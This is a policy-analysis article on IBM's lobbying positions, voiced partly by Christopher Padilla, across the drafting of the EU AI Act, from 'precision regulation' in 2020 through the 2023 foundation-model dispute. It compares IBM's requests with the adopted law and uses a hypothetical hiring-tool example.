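# Christopher Padilla and IBM's position on the EU AI Act

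## Padilla, IBM and the idea of regulating uses of AI

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The law sorts AI systems by the risk that their use poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it imposes stricter duties as the risk rises. IBM supported this design from 2021. It also argued that lawmakers should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Christopher Padilla ran IBM's government and regulatory affairs worldwide while the EU wrote the law.

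### Padilla and IBM's other voices

Padilla came to IBM from trade policy. *Christopher Padilla*, a profile from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists his posts under George W. Bush: assistant US trade representative from 2002 to 2005, then chief of staff to the deputy secretary of state, and later under secretary of commerce in charge of a trade agency with 2,000 staff. He spent about 15 years at IBM and announced his retirement in June 2024. In a parting interview with Axios, he said he was optimistic about technology regulation because governments had come to see the need for "global consistency". He added that this did not mean global regulation. He wanted national rules that fit together, which matters a good deal to a company that sells the same products in many countries.

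Few of Padilla's public remarks deal with the AI Act itself. Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and now at General Motors, spoke for the company on the Act more often, for instance in *The EU AI Act*, a discussion hosted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Jean-Marc Leclerc, whom IBM's *Government and Regulatory Affairs* lists as director of EU affairs, did this work in Brussels. Although their statements are not Padilla's own, IBM's published lobbying policy requires Government and Regulatory Affairs, the department he led, to approve all lobbying in advance. If that rule applied while he led the department, IBM's formal positions on the Act went through it.

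### Precision regulation

IBM calls its approach "precision regulation". Its founding text is *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper that Hagemann and Leclerc (2020) published on 21 January 2020. Ryan Hagemann and Leclerc were the Washington and Brussels directors of the IBM Policy Lab, which IBM launched at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

Padilla explained the motive that same day to two Bloomberg reporters, Brody and Carville (2020), in *The next frontier in tech policy*. He said that if companies took a "just-say-no approach", or waited, governments would be more likely to act after something had gone wrong, and the result would be "more of a prescriptive, top-down regulation". He also thought that compliance with standards could become a selling point and might lower a company's legal liability. Brody and Carville read the proposal as an attempt to find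 rules stricter than industry would write for itself and looser than governments might write alone. Padilla's account supports that reading, because IBM was asking for regulation partly to avoid a kind it liked less.

Under the proposal, every company that provides or owns an AI system would first quickly assess the harm the system could do. It would consider the intended use, the end user, how heavily that person relies on the system and how much the system does without human involvement. A low-risk use might need only a cursory look, while a high-risk use would need a second, detailed assessment, which the company would have to document, keep for a minimum period and make available for audit.

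The remaining duties in IBM's paper also rise with risk. Each company would name an official responsible for AI ethics. It would tell consumers and business customers what a system is for, though it could keep its source code and trade secrets private. Harmless uses might need no notice. If a system makes or recommends decisions that significantly affect individuals, the company would have to keep audit trails for its training and input data and be able to explain how the system reached a given conclusion. Companies would also test for bias before deployment and, for many uses, keep testing afterwards.

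Hagemann and Leclerc divided these responsibilities between "providers", who contribute research, tools and programming interfaces, and "owners", who train, control or operate the models in commercial use. These terms can mislead a reader of the AI Act, which defines a provider as the party that develops an AI system or model and places it on the EU market, and calls the organisation that uses a system in its work the deployer (the "user" in the 2021 draft). IBM's division also put training late in the chain, close to the customer. This described much business AI in early 2020 fairly well, but it fits large language models badly, because one company trains such a model on broad data before any customer has chosen a use for it.

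The paper called for regulation but proposed little new law. It included no new regulator, fines, list of high-risk uses or bans. On bias testing, Hagemann and Leclerc thought governments could get results "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". They preferred technical standards from bodies such as CENELEC in Europe and NIST in the United States, and suggested some protection from liability for companies that certified their compliance.

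Montgomery illustrated the idea when she testified before a US Senate committee in May 2023. She told the senators that a wrench can be used to assemble a desk or an airplane, but the rules for desks and airplanes depend mainly on use, not on the wrench (Montgomery, 2023). In written answers after the hearing, she added that the duties should fall on "those entities that are best equipped to remediate problems".

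The two statements are in tension. An aircraft maker can inspect every bolt its wrenches have tightened, but a company that builds on someone else's language model usually cannot inspect the training data and inherits any flaws in it. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that bias can spread this way, with inequalities in the training data carrying over into the many applications that others build on a model. If only the model's maker can fix a fault, Montgomery's principle would make the maker responsible, whatever the final use.

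### One model, two uses

Suppose a restaurant chain and a recruitment firm rent the same unmodified language model from the same supplier. The restaurant chain uses it to summarise menus. The recruitment firm uses it to build a tool that ranks job applications and passes the top twenty to an employer.

Under IBM's 2020 proposal, the restaurant chain would make a brief assessment, find little potential for harm and probably stop there. It ought to consider allergens first, because a summary that omits a nut warning can hurt someone, and a brief assessment could easily miss that risk. The recruitment firm would have to meet nearly all of the proposal's requirements, because its tool affects people's livelihoods, it discards most applications before a human reads them, and the employer relies on the ranking. The firm would document its assessment, disclose the tool's purpose, be ready to explain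 why an applicant ranked low, and test whether the rankings disadvantage groups such as women or older applicants. Anti-discrimination law would apply as it does to a human recruiter.

Padilla made much the same distinction. In a March 2024 interview (Daum, *Big Tech should be legally liable for deepfakes, IBM VP says*), he said that AI which recommends a restaurant or clothing "is low risk and should not really be regulated", while AI that helps with medical diagnoses or bank loans "deserves more government scrutiny".

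### The 2021 draft

The Commission's draft also regulated AI by use, but it had lawmakers decide which uses were dangerous. In slides for company lawyers, an IBM attorney outlined the draft's levels (IBM, 2023): prohibited uses, high-risk systems that need an assessment before they reach the market, and lighter transparency duties for some other systems. Most AI fell outside these levels.

| Level in the 2021 draft | Legal effect | Examples |
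|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | No one may sell or use the system for this purpose in the EU | Social scoring by public authorities |
| High-risk systems | Allowed if the system meets mandatory requirements and passes a conformity assessment before sale | Screening job applicants, credit scoring |
| Transparency duties | Allowed if people learn that they are dealing with AI or with AI-made content | Chatbots, deepfakes |
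| Everything else | No new duties; voluntary codes of conduct | Menu summaries, spam filters |

The recruitment tool in the example belongs in the second row. Its provider would have to manage risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep logs and make human oversight possible. It would also have to register the system in an EU database and monitor it after sale. The employer, as "user", would have to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system's performance. The restaurant chain would have no new duties unless it put the menu summaries into a chatbot, in which case customers would have to be told they were talking to a machine. The draft gave the company that trained the model no duties merely for supplying it.

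This follows a similar logic to precision regulation, and IBM welcomed it but raised objections in its 2021 submission. However, the similarity is weak evidence of IBM's influence. According to Brody and Carville, Bloomberg had already obtained a draft Commission white paper that planned new rules for "high-risk sectors" such as health care and transport, so the Commission was working on a risk-based law before IBM's paper appeared.

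### From proposal to law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes legislation. The European Parliament, which is directly elected, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, each adopt a position on the text. Their negotiators then meet the Commission behind closed doors, in what is called a trilogue, to try to agree on a single version, which Parliament and Council must both approve. The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state without a national law to implement it.

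The Act took a little over three years to pass through these stages. The Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021, and the Council settled its position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council's text touched on general-purpose AI but left the hard questions for the Commission to decide later. Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed duties for foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Those duties became the main dispute in the trilogue that followed. AmCham EU's *Balancing the AI Act* (2023) dates the political agreement to 8 December 2023.

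Parliament adopted the text on 13 March 2024, and IBM (2024) applauded the vote in a press release the same day. The Council approved it in May. The law, Regulation 2024/1689, is dated 13 June 2024 and came into force on 1 August, as TechFinitive's *IBM pushes for EU to make AI open and collaborative* notes. Its duties apply in stages, and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models followed in 2025. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act to simplify how it takes effect. The technology trade association CCIA Europe (2026) has pressed lawmakers to make the proposal more ambitious.

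### What IBM sells, and who would carry the duties

Padilla told Axios that hardware made up much more of IBM's revenue when he joined, and that IBM was now "a hybrid cloud and AI company". Its customers are mostly other organisations, which use IBM's tools and models to build their own systems. IBM (2021) made the same point to the Commission when it described AI tools as "building blocks". The company also trains a family of models called Granite, and IBM's *What is the Artificial Intelligence Act of the European Union* gives Granite as an example of the general-purpose models that the adopted law covers.

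Suppose the model in the hiring example is Granite. If the law attaches its duties to the hiring tool, the recruitment firm and the employer carry them, and IBM mainly has to answer its customer's questions. IBM would carry duties attached to the model itself for every copy it supplies, including the one that summarises menus. A use-based law therefore costs IBM less, but it still has costs. If IBM sold a finished hiring system under its own name, it would be the provider and have the full set of high-risk duties. Customers who find those duties too heavy may also buy less AI from IBM and other suppliers.

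Corporate Europe Observatory objects that rules of this kind would leave the development of general AI systems largely unregulated and burden only the companies that turn them into applications. It aimed the criticism at Microsoft and OpenAI. According to minutes of a March 2023 meeting, Microsoft asked the Commission to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". IBM therefore shared this principle with companies that had more at stake in large models. Their shared interest is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

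### The expert group and the lobbying figures

IBM also took part in the discussions that preceded the draft through Francesca Rossi, its global leader for AI ethics. She served on the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which, according to The New York Times' *Francesca Rossi*, was to advise on ethical guidelines and policy. The group included academics, other experts and executives, and Brody and Carville report that it recommended avoiding unnecessarily prescriptive rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes the group as dominated by industry, but that criticism of its membership doesn't establish how much Rossi or IBM shaped the advice.

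IBM's lobbying spending is easier to trace, because companies declare it in the EU's lobby register. For 2020, the year before the draft, LobbyFacts' *IBM Corporation (IBM)* shows spending of between €1.75 million and €2 million, and ten lobbyists, equivalent to 6.75 full-time posts. LobbyFacts, which republishes the register's data, warns that figures this high may be over-declared. It also counts 124 meetings with the Commission up to September 2021. Not all of these were about AI, as IBM's entry lists files including cybersecurity, digital taxes and the eco-design of servers.

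*The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021) ranked digital companies by their lobbying budgets in August 2021, and that budget put IBM joint seventh with Intel, Qualcomm and Vodafone. Google declared €5.75 million and Microsoft €5.25 million. IBM's spending has hardly changed since. Its disclosure, online in December 2025, gives the same band for its most recent filing, without naming the year. Amazon's spending rose from €2.75 million in the 2021 ranking to €9 million in *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (LobbyControl, 2026), and Meta now declares more than €10 million. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) listed the ten biggest technology spenders in October 2025, and IBM was no longer among them.

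Companies lobby through trade associations as well as directly. According to the biography in the precision regulation paper, Leclerc helped lead the American Chamber of Commerce's work on the digital economy in Brussels as a committee vice-chair. Corporate Europe Observatory counted seven meetings on AI between the Chamber and members of the European Parliament in March 2023.

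## What IBM asked for in 2021 and what the law gave it

IBM responded to the Commission's April 2021 draft with a five-page submission. The copy on the website of the Privacy + Security Academy, a training organisation, has no date or named author. Padilla does not appear in it, so its contents are IBM's position rather than his remarks.

IBM mostly praised the Commission's draft. It commended the Commission for following the recommendations of its expert group, on which IBM's Francesca Rossi had sat, and backed rules for "high-risk use cases, not the AI technology itself". It supported all the bans in Article 5, which covered subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. IBM added that it had already stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. It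 did not ask the Commission to narrow the exceptions, which let police use live biometric identification to look for missing children, terrorists and suspects in serious crimes.

IBM also supported the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and it did not object to fines. It asked for changes to definitions, the division of duties and enforcement.

### Tools, models and the party that carries the duties

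The European Commission had defined an AI system as software that uses one of the techniques listed in an annex and can, for objectives set by humans, generate outputs that influence its environment. IBM thought this would cover a lot of ordinary software, such as satellite navigation. It proposed limiting the definition to systems whose outputs "cannot be fully predicted" by their developer. That test might have excluded too much. A bank can score borrowers with a formula simple enough for its developer to work out any result by hand, but being refused a loan harms an applicant just as much when the developer could have predicted it.

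IBM also complained that the definition did not separate AI systems from the tools people use to build them. Its example was Watson Studio, a workspace where data scientists develop models, with components that help deploy a model and check its robustness and fairness. IBM argued that such a "building block" has no purpose until a customer gives it one, and asked for an explicit exclusion.

IBM acknowledged that the draft already put no high-risk duties on a general tool. Its more practical concern was who would be responsible once a customer had turned the tool into a high-risk system. Under Article 28 of the draft, a customer became the provider if it sold a high-risk system under its own name, changed the purpose of an existing high-risk system or substantially modified one. IBM's usual customer uses its own data to train a tool that is not high-risk into a system that is. IBM read Article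 28 as making that customer responsible, but wanted the text to make this explicit.

It gave a good reason. One company may build a whole system, or an integrator may assemble it from several vendors' tools, and the training data may come from either side. Without a clear rule, nobody knows who has to test for bias.

However, IBM also proposed a new paragraph under which suppliers of software, components, "pre-trained models and data" would not count as providers. This went further than IBM's reasoning supported, because that reasoning applies better to a tool the customer trains than to a model that already has flaws when the customer receives it.

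### Hiring tools and unachievable standards

IBM objected that the draft classed "all HR applications as high-risk" regardless of the danger they posed to fundamental rights. It feared that this would hold back improvements that could benefit both workers and employers, and asked the Commission to sort the applications by use. The complaint was somewhat overstated, since the draft's list left out some HR uses, such as payroll. The list did cover recruitment and selection, promotion and dismissal, task allocation, and the monitoring and evaluation of staff, which is most of what an employer might want AI for. IBM did not propose a test for deciding which applications should come off the list.

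IBM was more specific about two of the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 10(3) of the draft required training, validation and testing data to be "free of errors and complete". IBM said this was impossible to comply with, which is probably true for large data sets. It suggested instead requiring data "appropriately vetted for errors and completeness in accordance with industry standards".

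The second was Article 14(4), which required that the people overseeing a system be able to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. IBM replied that a developer cannot guarantee what a user will understand. The draft required measures that would enable understanding "as appropriate to the circumstances", which is not quite a guarantee. Full understanding was still a demanding standard for a large neural network, because even its developers do not fully understand it.

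### Standards, source code and time

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, and a product that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Article 41 of the draft let the Commission write its own "common specifications" where no such standard existed or where it found the existing ones insufficient. IBM wanted the Commission to request a standard first, and to write specifications only if the result was inadequate. It gave no real reason for this order, although it had already preferred technical standards to new AI-specific rules in its 2020 paper. Companies can also send engineers to the bodies that write standards, so they have more say over a standard than over a Commission specification.

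IBM wanted the draft's provision on source code deleted. That provision, Article 64(2), gave market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, access to a system's source code on a reasoned request if they needed it to assess conformity. IBM said disclosure could endanger trade secrets and intellectual property, went against established practice in international digital trade, and was not necessary for the authorities' work.

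IBM also complained that the draft provided for an authority in each member state "with no single point of contact", which it found inconsistent with the aim of a harmonised law. IBM may have wanted either one contact in each country or one for the whole EU. The draft already made each country's national supervisory authority the contact point for the Commission, and it allowed but did not require member states to set up a central contact point for companies.

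Finally, IBM thought 24 months was too little time before the law applied. Notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify some products, would need to hire and train staff, and the harmonised standards would have to be ready. IBM had the EU's medical device rules in mind.

### The requests against the adopted law

The table compares these requests with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the AI Act as adopted. A request counts as granted if the adopted text achieves what IBM wanted, even if the wording differs.

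| IBM's request in 2021 | Article | What the adopted law provides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude "building block" tools from the definition of an AI system | 3(1) | No exclusion for tools | Refused |
| Cover only software that genuinely uses AI | 3(1) | The system must infer how to generate its outputs; the annex of techniques is gone | Granted |
| Do not class every hiring and staff-management tool as high-risk | 6(3) | Exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, but never for profiling | Partly granted |
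| Replace "free of errors" | 10(3) | Data must be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" | Granted |
| Replace "fully understand" | 14(4) | Overseers must be able to "properly understand" the relevant capacities and limitations | Granted |
| Do not treat suppliers of tools and pre-trained models as providers | 25 | A customer that makes a system high-risk becomes its provider, but suppliers must assist by written agreement | Partly granted |
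| Allow Commission specifications only after standards prove insufficient | 41 | The Commission must request a standard first, but may also act if nobody accepts the request or the standard is late | Partly granted |
| Delete authorities' access to source code | 74(13) | Access remains, as a last resort | Partly granted |
| Name a single point of contact | 70(2) | One in each member state | Granted, if IBM meant a national contact |
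| Allow more than 24 months | 113 | 24 months for most rules, 36 for AI in certain regulated products | Partly granted |

Some of these labels are debatable. The source-code row could read "refused", because IBM asked for the power to be deleted and the law kept it, though with a higher threshold. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires an authority to show that it needs the code to assess conformity, as the draft did. The authority must also have exhausted testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. This added condition addresses part of IBM's third argument, because authorities cannot get the code if they can do without it.

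The final definition moved closer to IBM's position on ordinary software but further from it on intended purpose, which IBM had wanted the definition to be tied to. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* quotes the final wording, which covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" for "explicit or implicit objectives". A workspace that merely stores and runs a customer's code would probably fall outside this definition, since it infers nothing itself. But a component of Watson Studio that uses a model to look for bias in other models might well fall inside it.

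IBM obtained the supplier rule it needed most for its tools. Under Article 25(1), a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider, even if the original system was general-purpose. This closely resembles IBM's first amendment to Article 28. The adopted law dropped the blanket exemption for suppliers. The draft had mentioned their cooperation only in a recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding on its own, but the adopted law requires a written agreement on information, technical access and other help. Companies that publish free, open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, but those that publish general-purpose models are not, and the makers of such models have separate duties as providers.

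The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, explicitly added AI models to the list of things whose suppliers must sign such an agreement, and made breaches of the duty punishable by fines. If a customer converts a company's finished AI system to a high-risk use, the company can still avoid the separate duty to assist that customer, provided it clearly prohibited such conversions beforehand. IBM would probably not want to impose that prohibition when selling to a recruitment firm, which might need the system for a high-risk use.

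IBM's wording on standards would have let the Commission act if a standard proved inadequate, but made no provision for a standard that never arrived. The adopted Article 41 covers that case. The standards were late, and the 2026 amendment cites this delay, together with slow progress in setting up national authorities, as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

IBM had therefore been right to doubt the 24 months, though one of its two reasons applied less widely than the other. The shortage of trained staff at notified bodies mattered mainly for biometric systems and for AI built into products such as medical devices, because under the draft the provider of a hiring or credit-scoring tool would check its own conformity. The original timetable partly reflected this difference. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of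 application, two years after entry into force, while Article 113 gave product-related systems a third year.

### A hiring tool under three texts

Suppose the recruitment firm from the earlier example, whose tool ranks applications and passes on the top twenty, also sells a simpler product. This one only copies names, dates and qualifications from CVs into a standard form.

Under the 2021 draft, both products would probably be high-risk, because both are intended for recruitment and Article 6(2) allowed no exceptions for systems on the list. The firm would have to document, test and register the form-filler in much the same way as the ranking tool. IBM was objecting to this sort of result, and the objection seems reasonable.

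IBM's request would have taken the form-filler out of the high-risk category. Its effect on the ranking tool is less certain, because IBM asked for distinctions but did not specify them. Elsewhere in the submission, IBM said that the severity and probability of serious harm should decide whether a system is high-risk, and the ranking tool would be hard to exempt on that basis.

The adopted law starts from the same presumption as the draft and then lets a provider rebut it. As the European Commission's *Article 6* sets out, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider must show that at least one of four conditions applies:

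- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment on the high-risk list.

The form-filler fits the first condition. The ranking tool cannot be exempted, because under Article 6(3) a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. Ranking applicants by how well they are likely to do a job clearly fits that definition. The firm might argue that the tool meets the fourth condition because it only prepares a shortlist from which the employer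 chooses. That argument is weak, because the employer never sees the applicant ranked twenty-first, and the profiling rule would apply even if the tool met the condition.

The ranking tool therefore remains subject to the full set of high-risk duties, while the form-filler leaves the high-risk category. Before selling the form-filler, the firm must still write down why it considers the product exempt and register it in the EU database. It must also give the written assessment to a national authority on request. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration entry but kept the requirement to register. No authority has to approve the assessment in advance, which is convenient for honest providers but leaves some room for careless ones to claim the exemption wrongly.

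Many products will fall between these two. A tool that condenses each application into a paragraph for the recruiter may only repeat facts, or it may describe one candidate as an experienced leader and another as having changed jobs often, which begins to look like evaluation. The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples, but in May it was still collecting comments on its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). IBM got its principle that not every HR application is high-risk, but the profiling exception limits the principle's commercial value, because much of the AI that employers want to buy is meant to assess individuals.

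### Others who asked for the same things

The outcomes in the table are hard to credit to IBM, because many other organisations and governments were making similar points in the same months. CIPL (2021), a company-funded think tank on data policy, welcomed the draft on 29 July 2021 for covering high-risk uses "while not regulating the AI technology itself", which is almost IBM's phrase. The European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a joint statement by seven national AI associations, called the definition too broad because it took in almost any software. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association that had also taken part in the Commission's expert group, welcomed the proposal a few days later.

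National governments, which had a vote on the text, shared several of the concerns. In comments to the Council of the EU (2021), Portugal worried that people who merely upload AI models might become regulated entities. Bulgaria, in its comments to the Council of the EU (2021), singled out the data requirements, the criteria for high-risk systems and the division of responsibilities. The Council of the EU's compromise text of 29 November 2021, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), already changed the definition of an AI system. The Council of the EU (2022) later revised the articles on market surveillance to clarify when authorities could see source code.

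IBM may still have influenced the text, since companies lobby governments as well as the Commission, and a ministry's comment may begin as a company's briefing note. But a match between a request and an article does not show whether the change came from IBM, from a dozen others, or from officials who noticed for themselves that no large data set is free of errors.

Distinctive wording would be better evidence, and Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 contains one example. It called for data sets that were "appropriately vetted for errors", the same words IBM had proposed two years earlier. Someone in Parliament may have taken them from IBM's submission or from another organisation that used them, but they did not become law. The law's phrase, "to the best extent possible", came from the Council's text of December 2022. It is arguably stricter than IBM's version, since a provider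 cannot meet it just by showing that the rest of the industry is no more careful.

Legislators rejected IBM's proposed exemption for suppliers of pre-trained models and chose to regulate those suppliers instead. The exemption would have mattered more to IBM's later business than any change to the wording on data. In 2021 IBM was asking for little more than confirmation that such models would stay free of separate rules, but after ChatGPT appeared, few people in Brussels were willing to give it.

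## The 2023 dispute over foundation models

On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament voted to put duties on every company that supplies a foundation model. Two years earlier, IBM had asked legislators to exempt such suppliers. The vote, which covered Parliament's whole position on the Act, was 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Several national governments wanted much lighter rules, and by November their disagreement with Parliament had put the law at risk.

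### Three ways to treat a model

The European Parliament's proposed Article 28b would have applied before a foundation model reached the market, whether the provider released it on its own, built into a product, as an online service or as open source. The provider would have had to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, reduce them, and document any it could not remove. It would also have had to examine its training data for bias, involve independent experts in evaluating the model, and write instructions for companies that build on it. Providers of generative models, which produce content such as text and images, would have had to add safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on.

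Article 28b would have required the supplier in the earlier example to do all this before either the restaurant chain or the recruitment firm became its customer. The Council's position of December 2022 depended on whether a system might have high-risk uses. Kutterer (2024) points out in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that a supplier could have avoided the Council's rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms. The recruitment firm would then have had to find another model or break the terms.

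In October 2023 the negotiators moved towards a two-tier compromise, described in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023). Every provider would document its model and show that it respected copyright. Providers of the most powerful models would also assess systemic risks and accept audits. The plan lasted about two weeks, until France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules for foundation models at a Council working group on 9 November. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Kohn and van Neerven attribute the reversal to pressure from national AI companies, above all Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral, which feared that regulation would leave them further behind American and Chinese competitors.

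In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the three governments proposed an alternative, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to provide a model card, a document with details such as the model's size, intended use, limitations, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, though governments could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the code. As an example, Fortune (2023) wrote that the law would cover OpenAI's ChatGPT application but not GPT-4, the model underneath it.

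The Commission then offered a softer version of the two tiers, and on 28 November the Council of the EU asked governments whether they could accept a similar text.

| Proposal | Duties for every model | Extra duties for the most capable models | Open-source models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Reduce risks, check data, test, document, register | None | Same duties |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Model card under a code of conduct | None; the three governments opposed tiers | No special rule |
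| Council presidency, 28 November 2023 | Evaluate, document, respect copyright, summarise training content, mark AI output | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | Possible exemption, put to governments as a question |

### IBM's guide for policymakers

IBM published its own answer in 2023, in a guide by Christina Montgomery, Francesca Rossi and Joshua New of the IBM Policy Lab. IBM's summary, *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, lists four requests: promote transparency, use flexible approaches, differentiate between kinds of business models, and carefully study emerging risks. IBM also asks that any framework be "appropriately focused on the deployers of AI systems". It addressed these requests to policymakers in general rather than proposing amendments to Article 28b, and three of the four would fit quite different laws. For example,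 both Parliament's documentation duties and the three governments' model cards promote transparency.

The focus on deployers is more definite, because it would leave most of the work to the recruitment firm and the employer. The request about business models probably also reflects IBM's position as a supplier to other companies. In September 2023, Montgomery said IBM was not part of the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI and Meta because its use cases were different, according to the Tyler Morning Telegraph's *IBM exec explains the difference between it and prominent AI competitors* (2023). A law that treated business suppliers more lightly than the makers of consumer chatbots would have suited IBM.

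IBM acknowledged that foundation models bring new problems. The summary mentions false but plausible output and says the models can amplify existing risks. Even so, SwissCognitive's *AI is getting smarter with foundation models* (2023), an IBM Research article from eleven days before Parliament's vote, cited the Commission's original draft as an example of the "precise regulations" the world needed. That draft had no specific duties for foundation models.

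IBM emphasizes the responsibility of deployers, but another of its articles, *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* in Inquirer Business, calls for holding creators of AI accountable as well. It gives the example of a developer who should be liable for the harm when their financial algorithm promotes fraud. The two positions are compatible if IBM meant that developers should be liable for harm after it occurs, while deployers carry most of the duties beforehand.

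### What the trade associations said

Six trade associations were more specific about the EU text in a joint statement of 27 November 2023, published as DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023). They objected that labels such as "high impact" had no clear link to the risk of the systems people would build, and that new copyright duties did not belong in the Act. They also wanted the law to establish a way for model providers to pass necessary information to deployers. One signatory was the software association BSA, whose *Tech-à-Tech Featuring IBM's Jean-Marc Leclerc* (2024) lists IBM as a member.

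Four days earlier, DIGITALEUROPE and national industry associations had written a letter supporting governments that wanted to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023) also argued that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable". IBM may well have agreed with much of this, but the four requests in its guide include nothing about copyright or a capability threshold, so these objections can be attributed only to the associations.

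The three governments came closer to IBM's language when they wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", which is nearly what IBM had told the Commission in 2021. But Microsoft and several associations had made the same argument, and Kohn and van Neerven's account of Aleph Alpha and Mistral gives a more direct explanation for the governments' change of mind.

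### Padilla's charge against Microsoft

On 5 December 2023, the day before the final trilogue began, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open development of AI. Its members included Dell, Sony, AMD, Intel, universities and start-ups. Darío Gil, then IBM's research director, wrote in *The future of AI is too important* (2023) that more than 40 organisations had joined and that work on the alliance had taken six months. The launch date may therefore have had little to do with the EU negotiations, although negotiators were still arguing over an exemption for open-source AI.

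In the Associated Press report on the launch, *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023), Padilla described the opposing camp's tactics as "a classic regulatory capture approach of trying to raise fears about open-source innovation". Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. Padilla said this had been "the Microsoft model for decades". He said Microsoft had opposed open-source programs that could compete with Windows or Office and was now "taking a similar approach". David Cox, who runs AI models at IBM Research, later made much the same comparison in *Open Source Wins*.

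Padilla did not mention the AI Act in the remark, and Microsoft's requests in Brussels do not fit the remark well. In a position paper of 13 October 2023, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Microsoft asked for the Act to cover "only the most capable category of models", which would have exempted smaller models, including open-source ones. Microsoft also asked legislators to remove references to independent experts. These requests served Microsoft's interests, but they would also have loosened the law for its competitors.

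Some of the people who raised fears about open models had no product to protect. O'Brien also quotes David Evan Harris, a scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, who was worried about disinformation, and Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, who called it "completely irresponsible" to release such models without guardrails. IBM had its own commercial interest. It had backed the open-source operating system Linux since the 1990s, and it sells tools and services to companies that build on other people's models.

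Companies lobbied heavily in Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. About two-thirds of the 277 meetings that members of Parliament registered were with industry. The group's report names Google, Microsoft and Meta repeatedly, but not IBM. IBM may have attended some of the 84 meetings or been represented by an association, but it is impossible to tell from the totals.

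### IBM's case against licensing

IBM published a policy post, *Why We Must Protect an Open Innovation Ecosystem for AI*, on the day of the launch. *The Push for Open Systems*, an account of the launch by the analyst firm Futurum Group, attributes the post to "New", presumably the Joshua New who had co-written the guide. The post's first request was that policymakers not regulate the technology itself or create a licensing regime for AI.

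Under a licensing regime, a company would need the state's permission to develop or release certain models. IBM's article in Inquirer Business called this "a serious blow to open innovation" and warned of regulatory capture, a phrase Padilla also used. A large company can afford lawyers and a long approval process more easily than a university group can. Licensing is also hard to combine with open release, since anyone who downloads a model can modify it, and each modified version might need its own licence. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, had already said that pausing or licensing AI altogether would not be effective, as the Lokmat Times (2023) reported.

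The argument against licensing is fairly strong, but it had little bearing on the choice in Brussels. Article 28b would have required providers to meet its standards and register their models, but not to get an authority's approval before release. Its heaviest burden on open-source developers would have been the testing and paperwork, which a small team might struggle to complete.

### Flaws in the model and weights in the wild

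Suppose the recruitment firm's ranking tool scores women lower because of patterns the model learned in training. The firm can detect this by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. It can then change the tool's instructions, train the model further if the supplier allows it, or stop using the tool. But it cannot examine the original training data. Its corrections also will not help the supplier's other customers, whereas the supplier could correct the model once for all of them.

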